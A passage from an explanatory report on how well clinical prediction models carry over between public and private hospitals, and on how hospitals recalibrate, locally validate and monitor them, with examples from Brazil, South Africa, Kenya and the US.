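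Even this ratio doesn't isolate the hospitals' effect. Corrêa and colleagues note that the scores may not capture the severity of Covid-19 or the effects of poverty, and that patients in the public hospitals may have started treatment later. The main private hospital was also a 724-bed referral centre, while both public hospitals offered a lower level of specialist care. A comparison of these four hospitals therefore can't separate the effect of ownership from that of specialisation.

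The researchers also suggest that public units expanded proportionally more during the pandemic and so had less experienced staff, but the study's bed counts don't clearly show a larger expansion. Intensive-care beds rose from 90 to 288 in the public hospitals and from 54 to 199 in the private ones, a slightly larger proportional increase. The public hospitals expanded proportionally more only if the main private hospital's original capacity includes the 95 beds in its step-down units, which provide care between intensive care and an ordinary ward.

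Recalibrating with a single ratio would correct the average prediction but would still be wrong for many individual patients. Before adjustment, the odds of death were 1.6 times higher in the public units for patients who received dialysis, but 4.9 times higher for those who did not.

### A South African model built in public emergency departments

Fuller, Hasan and colleagues (2023), in *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model*, built a model to predict whether people arriving at emergency departments with suspected Covid-19 would die or need intensive care or breathing support. The model used 282,051 patients' age, vital signs, symptoms, long-term illnesses and need for oxygen. All the training data came from seven public hospitals in South Africa's Western Cape province.

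| Test patients | Had the outcome | AUROC | Average predicted risk divided by observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Cape, same period | 4.0% | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Western Cape, Omicron wave | 2.0% | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| United Kingdom, first wave | 22.1% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Sudan | 35.7% | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The British patients came from emergency departments in a mostly public health system, and the Sudanese patients came from two government referral hospitals. The model therefore lost much of its accuracy without being moved to a private system, which shows that a model from one public hospital will not necessarily work in another. The comparison with Sudan is especially difficult because half the patients there had incomplete records and three of the model's inputs, including level of consciousness, were unavailable.

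The AUROC of 0.91 may also overstate how well the model predicts. Its most important input was the need for oxygen, and the outcome included going onto a ventilator or breathing mask in the emergency department. About one in six patients with the outcome had already received one of these treatments there, and the model would easily identify them if it counted them as needing oxygen. An earlier logistic regression from the same team had a lower AUROC in the Western Cape (0.87) but a higher one in the United Kingdom (0.79). In Sudan its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance.

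Fuller and colleagues did not test the model on South African private patients. One of its inputs, a weakened immune system, mostly from HIV, could relate to risk differently in that group. About 17% of the public patients had a weakened immune system recorded. *COVID-19 hospitalization and mortality and hospitalization-related utilization and expenditure*, a study of people with private insurance, found no association between HIV and death from Covid-19, although research on public patients had found one. About 4.7% of insured people were in an HIV treatment programme, while 14% of the general population had HIV. The model might also overestimate private patients' risk, since Covid-19 patients died less often in private hospitals.

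### Tests from one sector to the other

Clear examples of a model trained in one sector and tested in the other are hard to find for Brazil, South Africa or US safety-net hospitals. Wichmann and colleagues grouped their 18 Brazilian hospitals by region, so their results reveal little about differences between public and private hospitals. *Covid-19 vaccination priorities defined on machine learning* describes another Brazilian model, trained mainly on data from private care. Only 33.5% of the hospital stays in its data were in the public system, compared with 57.7% nationally, and the researchers say the model needs testing on other populations.

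The closest American example is a model that predicts sudden kidney damage up to 48 hours ahead. The AI company DeepMind developed it with records from the federally run Veterans Health Administration. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes how researchers rebuilt parts of the model and tested it on 278,813 stays at 118 veterans' hospitals and 165,359 stays at the university's hospital. About 94% of the patients in DeepMind's data were men, and the rebuilt model was less accurate for women at both the veterans' hospitals and the university's.

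The researchers then used Michigan data to extend the model from 160 decision trees to 170. Overall accuracy at Michigan improved, and the gap in accuracy between men and women there narrowed. But when they tested the extended model at the veterans' hospitals again, the gap widened. It remained even when they compared women with similar characteristics in the two systems, so they suspect that differences in care were partly responsible. The study is only a loose test of public against private care, because the University of Michigan is itself a public institution and the two groups of patients had very different proportions of men and women.

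*Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* (Das, Kundu and Tanny, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.722 at a public cancer institute for a model trained at three private hospitals in Bangladesh. This evidence is weak because the origin of the data is unclear and recorded mortality was suspiciously similar in all four hospitals, at 43% to 44%. Epic's sepsis model had its highest AUROC at a safety-net hospital, so models do not always do worse in hospitals for poorer patients.

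A better study would include dozens of hospitals from each sector of one country, with the same types of ward and the same way of recording data. Researchers would train one model on private patients and another on an equal number of public patients, then test both at hospitals left out of training. If the private model had a lower AUROC in public hospitals than in private ones, they could compare it with the public model's AUROC on the same public patients to estimate how much of the loss came from training in the other sector and how much from patients who are harder to rank. They would also need to check calibration and follow patients after transfer or discharge.

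Brazil's respiratory registry is publicly available and records each patient's hospital and whether it is public or private, so researchers could already do much of this for Covid-19. The registry does not record how severely ill patients were on arrival, so researchers could not tell how far differences in severity explained the results.

### Whether a model should know the type of hospital

Adding hospital type to a model's inputs can improve calibration when the other inputs do not fully explain why patients in one sector die more often. Whether to include it depends on how the hospital will use the prediction. For example, if 1,000 patients go to public hospitals and 1,000 equally ill patients go to private ones, poorer care in the public hospitals might mean that 300 patients die there, compared with 200 in the private ones.

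| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 300 | 200 |
| Predicted without hospital type | 250 | 250 |
| Deaths divided by that prediction | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Predicted with hospital type | 300 | 200 |
| Deaths divided by that prediction | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A doctor who wants to know a patient's actual risk should use the second prediction. A ministry should not use it to compare hospitals, because it counts the 100 extra deaths from poorer care as expected. A public hospital could then appear to perform well even though some of the patients who died there would have survived in a private hospital.

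The same prediction can help or harm public patients, depending on how it is used. If a health service sends extra nurses to the patients at highest risk, a model that includes hospital type directs more help to public hospitals. Baqui and colleagues similarly recommend using their findings to direct more resources to strained public hospitals. But if doctors give scarce beds to the patients most likely to survive, a public patient could be denied a bed because care in public hospitals is worse.

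Leaving hospital type out can also be unfair. Brazil's intensive-care association recommends comparing units with SAPS 3, which does not include hospital type. *Contemporary validation of a SAPS 3 customized version* (Soares, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested the score on 262,198 patients in 177 units in Brazil and Uruguay. The standard version predicted that 19.0% of patients would die, a version recalibrated to Brazilian patients predicted 16.6%, and 16.4% died. The main results combine public and private hospitals, and 64% of the units were in private ones, so the results do not show whether the predictions were accurate in each sector.

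With the recalibrated SAPS 3 score, the middle half of units had a ratio of observed to predicted deaths between 0.77 and 1.17. A public unit with a high ratio might provide worse care, receive patients later in their illness or run fewer tests. Running fewer tests can raise the ratio because SAPS 3, like APACHE II, counts missing results as normal, which can make predicted deaths too low.

A fairer comparison of hospitals would measure differences between patients directly, such as how long they had been ill before arriving, and include them in the prediction. It would leave out bed shortages and staffing, because including them would hide their effect on deaths. For bedside predictions, however, measurements of beds and staffing would be better inputs than a public or private label, because a well-equipped public hospital and a crowded one have the same label, and it would not change if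 the hospital improved.

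## Adjusting a model to a new hospital and checking it again

A hospital can adjust a model from elsewhere to fit its own patients. The adjustment can be as small as a new alert threshold or as large as a new model trained from scratch. Larger adjustments correct more kinds of error but need more local data. Whether there is enough data usually depends on the number of events, meaning patients who had the outcome, because 10,000 records with only 50 deaths provide little information about which patients die.

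### Six adjustments and the data they need

| Adjustment | What it corrects | What it leaves | Local events needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Too many or too few alerts | Wrong risks, poor ranking | 140–180 |
| New intercept | Risks too high or too low on average | Risks too extreme or too timid, poor ranking | 100–200 |
| New intercept and slope | Wrong average, and risks too extreme or too timid | Poor ranking | 400, or far more if the model ranks poorly |
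| Re-estimated weights | Inputs whose link with the outcome differs locally | Missing inputs, a misleading outcome | 300 for 19 inputs |
| Transfer learning | Patterns in a neural network that don't fit local patients | Missing inputs, a misleading outcome | No established figure |
| New local model | Any error that local records can reveal | Chance errors from having few patients | 300 for 19 inputs with regression, over 200 per input with machine learning |

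Changing the threshold changes who gets an alert but leaves the predicted risks as they were. That may be enough for a single yes-or-no decision. Suppose doctors want to act on risks of 20% or more, which means odds of 0.25, and the true odds at their hospital are twice what the model predicts. Lowering the threshold to a predicted risk of 11%, or odds of 0.125, would flag the same patients as correcting every patient's risk and keeping the threshold at 20%. But the uncorrected risks would still mislead a doctor who quoted them to patients, or a ministry that added them up to predict deaths.

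*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) works out how many events a hospital needs to measure a model's accuracy. Its example is a British model that predicts which Covid-19 inpatients will deteriorate. In the example, 43% of inpatients deteriorated, and measuring the model's sensitivity at a 30% threshold to within five percentage points takes 178 events, meaning 178 patients who deteriorate. The WHO toolkit's minimum of 138 tuberculosis cases comes from the same formula.

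A new intercept adds the same amount, a, to every patient's log-odds. Writing logit(p) for log(p / (1 − p)), the adjustment is

logit(p_new) = a + logit(p_old)

If 10% of patients have the outcome, 100 events are enough to measure the ratio of observed to predicted events to within about 20%, and 400 events to within about 10%. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, samples of 2,000 survey records, which typically included 157 to 225 events, were enough for a new intercept to meet the researchers' calibration standard in at least 92% of repetitions. The researchers warn that this sample size is not a general minimum.

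An intercept can't help when a model's risks are too extreme, because it moves them all in the same direction. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, describe two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers had refitted the intercept. Correcting this requires a slope, b, as well:

logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old)

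The "stretched" version of the imaginary sepsis model, for example, predicted a 92% risk for a group in which 60% developed sepsis, and a 0.2% risk for a group in which 2% did. With a = −0.81 and b = 0.5, the formula turns 92% into 60% and 0.2% into 2%, and also corrects the two groups in between.

Whittle and colleagues cite a calculation by Richard Riley and colleagues that measuring the slope to within 0.15 takes 408 events for the British Covid-19 model, which had an AUROC of 0.77. A slope is harder to measure when a model gives everyone similar risks, and the number of events needed is roughly inversely proportional to the variance of the log-odds. By Austin and Steyerberg's formula, that variance is about five times smaller at an AUROC of 0.63 than at 0.77, so a model that weak could need about 2,000 events.

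### When the weights themselves are wrong

Adjusting the slope of a logistic regression multiplies every weight by the same number, so it can't lower the weight of an input that matters less locally while raising the weight of one that matters more. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* gives an example, using a model that predicts whether a couple will have a baby through IVF. Researchers adjusted the model to new patients in three ways, and the table lists some of its weights.

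| Input | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | All weights re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Each year of infertility | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.016 |
| Sperm injected into the egg (ICSI) | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| No earlier pregnancy | −0.077 | −0.077 | −0.057 | −0.143 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

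Updating the intercept alone hardly changed it, so the original model's predictions were about right on average. Updating the slope reduced all the other weights by about a quarter. Re-estimating the weights changed the model much more. ICSI had raised the predicted odds of a birth by 24% in the original model but made almost no difference in the new patients, and the weight for male infertility changed sign. Some of these changes may be due to chance, which is the main danger of re-estimating many weights at once.

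*Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss*, a planned study, calculates that updating a model with 19 candidate inputs requires 1,810 patients, 293 of whom have the outcome. The calculation uses a sample-size method meant for developing models, so a hospital with enough data to re-estimate every weight also has about enough to build its own regression model.

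Statisticians can use a statistical test to choose how much to adjust a model. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI*, a study of two models of early death after heart valve replacement, used closed testing. This procedure compares four options: no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and new weights. Statisticians adopt new weights only if there is strong enough evidence that they differ from the old ones. Small hospitals have less data, so they will tend to get a small adjustment even if their patients need new weights.

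Transfer learning has no comparable rule. The amount of data it needs depends on how many of the network's weights are retrained and how similar the hospitals are. Retraining on data from about 360 local patients improved the Oxford Covid-19 network's performance in Ho Chi Minh City, but not enough to make it useful there.

Liu, Pond and colleagues (2025) cite a requirement of more than 200 events per input to train a new machine-learning model stably, while the median in published work is 12.5. By this standard, the 22-input Covid-19 models in Brazil would need over 4,400 deaths, but the average hospital in that study had about 130. Local models still had the highest AUROC at 11 of the 18 hospitals. A model can therefore rank patients usefully with far fewer events than stable training requires, although its predictions for individual patients might change a lot if the hospital trained it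 on a different sample.

### A Brazilian equation for an intensive-care score

SAPS 3, the score that Brazil's intensive-care association recommends for comparing units, shows what recalibration does in practice. Staff add up a patient's points from information recorded around the time of admission, and an equation converts the points into a risk of dying in hospital. The standard equation, published in 2005, is

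log-odds = −32.6659 + 7.3068 × ln(score + 20.5958)

Researchers at a national registry fitted a new one to data from more than 1.3 million patients in 1,239 Brazilian units:

log-odds = −20.9447 + 4.8942 × ln(score + 1)

For a patient with 80 points, the standard equation gives −32.6659 + 7.3068 × 4.6111 = 1.03, which is a 73.6% risk of death. The Brazilian equation gives −20.9447 + 4.8942 × 4.3944 = 0.56, or 63.7%. If 64 of 100 such patients die, the unit appears to have saved about ten lives under the standard equation, which predicts about 74 deaths.

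| SAPS 3 score | Standard equation | Brazilian equation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| 60 | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| 80 | 73.6% | 63.7% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 83.8% |

The Brazilian equation lowers the odds of death by 9% at a score of 40 and by 37% at a score of 80. A new intercept alone would have lowered the odds by the same proportion at every score. The change is close to a new intercept and slope, but the constant inside the logarithm changed too.

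Soares and colleagues tested both equations on 262,198 patients admitted to 177 units in 2022 and 2023. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.86 with the standard equation and 0.98 with the Brazilian one. The AUROC was 0.841 for both, because a patient with more points has a higher risk under either equation. The Brazilian equation was slightly less accurate within groups than overall, with a ratio of 0.97 for medical patients and 1.05 for surgical ones, because one equation can't correct different errors in both.

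The test may not have been fully independent, because some patients could have been in both datasets. The registry covers about half of Brazil's adult intensive-care units, and its data are from 2023 and 2024. Only eight of the 177 units were in Uruguay, which had supplied no data to the Brazilian registry.

An older study shows that an equation made for a region doesn't always fit that region. The developers of SAPS 3 also published an equation for Central and South America. *External validation of SAPS 3 and MPM0-III scores in 48,816 patients* (Moralez, Rabello and colleagues, 2017) compared it with the standard equation, using 2013 data from 72 Brazilian units.

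| Patients admitted | Equation | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Observed / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Standard | 16.4% | 16.5% | 1.00 |
| 2013 | Central and South American | 21.7% | 16.5% | 0.75 |
| 2022–23 | Standard | 19.0% | 16.4% | 0.86 |
| 2022–23 | Brazilian | 16.6% | 16.4% | 0.98 |

In 2013, a hospital would have done better with the worldwide equation than with the regional one. Moralez and colleagues suggest that care had improved since the score was developed. Their sample may also have been unusual, because 90% of the hospitals were private. None of the equations was accurate in the public hospitals. Several smaller Brazilian studies, mostly of patients with cancer or kidney injury, had found the regional equation accurate.

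The share of patients who died was almost the same in both periods, but the average score rose from 44.3 to 46.6, so the standard equation predicted more deaths. Patients may have been sicker but received better care. Staff may also have recorded more abnormal results, which would raise scores even if patients were no sicker.

Recalibration also changes how a unit's results look. The median unit had a ratio of 0.83 with the standard equation and 0.95 with the Brazilian one. A unit with a ratio of 1.0 under the standard equation would have appeared to perform as expected, even though most units had lower ratios. If Brazilian units now save more patients than they used to, that improvement becomes the expected result under the new equation. Soares and colleagues point out that units using the new equation can no longer compare their ratios with those from other studies or registries.

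### Kenyan public hospitals

Recalibration corrected most of the error in a child pneumonia model in Kenya, but some of the error returned within a few years. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* (Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues, 2023) used records from 20 public hospitals. The model came from Malawi, where 3.2% of the children in the original study had died, compared with 8.1% in the Kenyan hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The calibration intercept was 0.81, so the real odds of death were about 2.2 times the predicted odds. The calibration slope was close to 1.

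The researchers fitted a new intercept and slope using data from 30,343 children, 2,458 of whom died. They then tested the adjusted model on 20,326 children admitted to the same hospitals from 2019 to 2021. The calibration intercept was 0.13 and the slope 1.08, so a typical child's odds of dying were still about 14% higher than predicted. Mortality had risen to 9.6%, and the share of children with severely low oxygen had risen from 13% to 24%.

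Adjusting the model cut its error to about a sixth of the original. Ogero and colleagues still conclude that it falls short because its calibration intercept was not 0 and its slope was not 1. That standard is too strict, since no model meets it exactly in new patients. A better reason for caution is that using the model was only slightly better than treating all children, or none, as high-risk, and only if the risk at which doctors would act was between about 20% and 40%.

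### Hospitals with too few patients

The Kenyan researchers had data on 2,458 deaths, which is far more data than most single hospitals have. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) studied three hospitals in one Tennessee network that all used the LACE+ Index, which predicts whether a patient will die or return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. They compared the number of patients that statistical guidelines require for recalibration with the average number available in each training year.

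| Hospital | Patients required | Patients available |
|---|---|---|
| Urban academic | 14,244 | 42,303 |
| Larger rural | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Smaller rural | 15,299 | 905 |

At its 2024 rate of admissions, the smaller rural hospital would need almost ten years to collect enough patients, and the oldest records would be out of date by then. The required samples are so large partly because the index ranks patients poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63 at the academic hospital and 0.56 at the smaller rural one.

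An adjustment fitted at the academic hospital worked less well at the rural hospitals in the same network. Fitting it to all three hospitals' pooled records made little difference, because the academic hospital supplied at least 88% of them. Adjustments fitted only to local patients were closer to ideal on average but varied more from year to year.

Brown and colleagues also tried enlarging the local data by copying existing patient records until there were enough. This seemed to work at the larger rural hospital but not at the smaller one. Since copies contain no new information, the larger hospital's 3,187 patients were probably already enough for a reasonable adjustment.

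In a separate simulation with US intensive-care data, researchers used neural networks to generate artificial patients. They concluded that the artificial patients can help small hospitals, but simpler methods often did better. For the smallest hospitals in the South, the adjusted model's distance from ideal calibration (0 is best) was 0.77 using local data alone, 0.39 with the best artificial data, and 0.16 with an adjustment fitted to real patients from all the southern hospitals. Pooling may have worked better there than in Tennessee because no single group of hospitals supplied nearly all the data.

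### Finding the cause first

Swaminathan and colleagues object to recalibrating a model as soon as its predicted risks prove wrong. They imagine a model that predicts cancer recurrence, built at Hospital A, that is badly calibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. Hospital B could adjust the model to its own grades. But if its pathologists are about to adopt Hospital A's grading method, the adjusted model will soon be wrong and Hospital B will need the original again.

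Prostate cancer provides a real example. In a screening trial, staff asked every man about his family history and recorded even a distant relative diagnosed in old age. In ordinary care, doctors tended to write down only striking cases, such as a brother with aggressive cancer at 50. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in ordinary records than in the trial. Anyone who knows about this difference in recording can choose the right version of a model for a new hospital without collecting outcomes there.

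This approach works well when someone can identify the cause. Often several causes act together, and a hospital may lack the data to separate them, as Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge. If the hospital has to use the model in the meantime, recalibrating it is probably better than using risks known to be wrong, provided the hospital first checks for simple faults such as a mistake in units. Recalibration does little for a model that barely predicts the outcome, such as the blood-pressure model from Boston.

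### The dispute over external and local testing

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that no number of successful tests can prove that a model will work in the next hospital, because patients, measurements and medical care vary between places and change over time. One example is a model that predicts death from Covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Observed deaths averaged 65% of the predicted number, but the prediction interval for a new group ran from 23% to 189%. The paper still recommends more external validation, in many places at once, followed by a local test before a hospital uses the model.

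*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* proposes that each hospital test a model on its own past records, then run it in "silent mode", in which the software records predictions without showing them to staff. The hospital would compare these predictions with patients' outcomes, adjust the model and repeat the test regularly. The paper argues that a model of hospital readmission that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai would be suspicious, because patients and care differ so much between those cities. It also notes that a model's usefulness depends on what staff do after an alert, which a test on another hospital's records can't measure.

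Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) make a longer version of the argument in *All models are local* and suggest that external validation may not even be necessary. They propose that a hospital without data run a silent pilot rather than rely on a test from a similar hospital, because there is no validated way to measure similarity and two hospitals with similar patients may work very differently.

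Those who want to keep external validation argue that one good study can protect many hospitals from a poor model. Collins and colleagues cite the comparison of QRISK2 with Framingham, the model Britain's guideline body recommended at the time. The comparison showed that Framingham was miscalibrated and that using it at the treatment thresholds of the day had no net benefit. A single family practice would have struggled to discover this, because few of its patients have a heart attack in any one year. Si and colleagues also call external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was developed, though they agree that researchers must keep repeating it.

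About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive-care unit, many with fewer than five beds. Swaminathan and colleagues also object that studying a sepsis model separately at each hospital would cost too much and take too long. Their co-author Nigam Shah also co-wrote the proposal for recurring local validation, so the two positions appear closer than the papers' titles suggest.

Suppose a small unit admits 250 patients a year and 25 of them die. The unit would need about 16 years to collect the 408 events required to measure a slope. If a model had predicted 50 deaths in the first year, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths would be 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.73. One year is therefore enough to detect a model that predicts twice as many deaths as occur, but not one that is wrong by 20%.

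External tests at several hospitals are better than a local test for rejecting poor models and finding out how much performance varies. Only a local test directly measures how a model performs in a particular hospital. A small hospital needs the external evidence more than a large one, because its own test will be imprecise.

### Checking again after the model is in use

A model can become badly calibrated while its AUROC stays the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the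 AUROC would have missed the worsening calibration.

Frequent updating can also fit a model to chance variation. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared updating on a fixed schedule, as often as every three months, with closed testing, which keeps the current model unless the data support a change. Closed testing led to fewer updates whatever the interval. Simple updates may also stop being enough. Soares and colleagues report that the developers of APACHE III, another intensive-care score, repeatedly adjusted its weights, then replaced it with APACHE IV when it no longer met expectations.

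The suicide-screening study suggests deciding in advance how much error is acceptable, based on what staff will do with the result and how many patients they can refer. In a very large sample, an error too small to matter can still be statistically significant. In a small sample, a wide confidence interval means the hospital needs more data before concluding that the model's error is acceptable.

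When staff prevent complications by acting on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes used to check the model. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a serious complication, and nurses respond by watching them closely, which prevents half of the 40 expected complications. The hospital's next check finds 20 complications where the model predicted 40. If the hospital recalibrates the risk to 20% and nurses act only on risks above 30%, they will stop watching such patients closely, and 40 of the next 100 will have complications. A silent trial avoids this problem because staff can't respond to predictions they don't see. Once the model is in use, the hospital needs to record which patients received extra care because of an alert.

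### Rules on testing and the hospitals that do it

Much of the regulation concerns the companies that make models. In the United States, a 2024 federal rule required developers of certified health-record software to give users the information they need to evaluate AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Having this information makes it easier for hospitals to test a model locally, but doesn't oblige them to do so. The article also reports that President Trump revoked an earlier executive order on AI, halting some safety and transparency requirements.

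In draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, asks manufacturers for test data from clinical sites that did not supply the training data and advises against relying on a single site, according to a summary by the software company Onix-Systems. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to take account of the setting where people will use them, and organisations using such systems to monitor them. The WHO's guidance on tuberculosis software is more specific about local testing, since it tells programmes to set the threshold for their own population.

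A University of Minnesota study led by Paige Nong found that US hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. Nong says in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* that rural hospitals and others with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may have been designed for very different patients. Local testing is therefore least common in the hospitals most likely to need it. Nong's team suggests that some hospitals skip testing because of its cost, a lack of technical staff or a belief that nobody requires it.

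*Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, found the same shortages of money, staff and data. Even researchers who developed models for rural areas most often tested them on a random portion of the original data.

Brazil's intensive-care registry offers one way around these limits. Its member units already collect the same data in the same way, so its researchers were able to find that the standard SAPS 3 equation overestimated deaths and publish a replacement. Any unit, even one with five beds, can use the new equation without analysing its own records. But the equation fits the average Brazilian unit, so it may still give the wrong risks in an unusual one.
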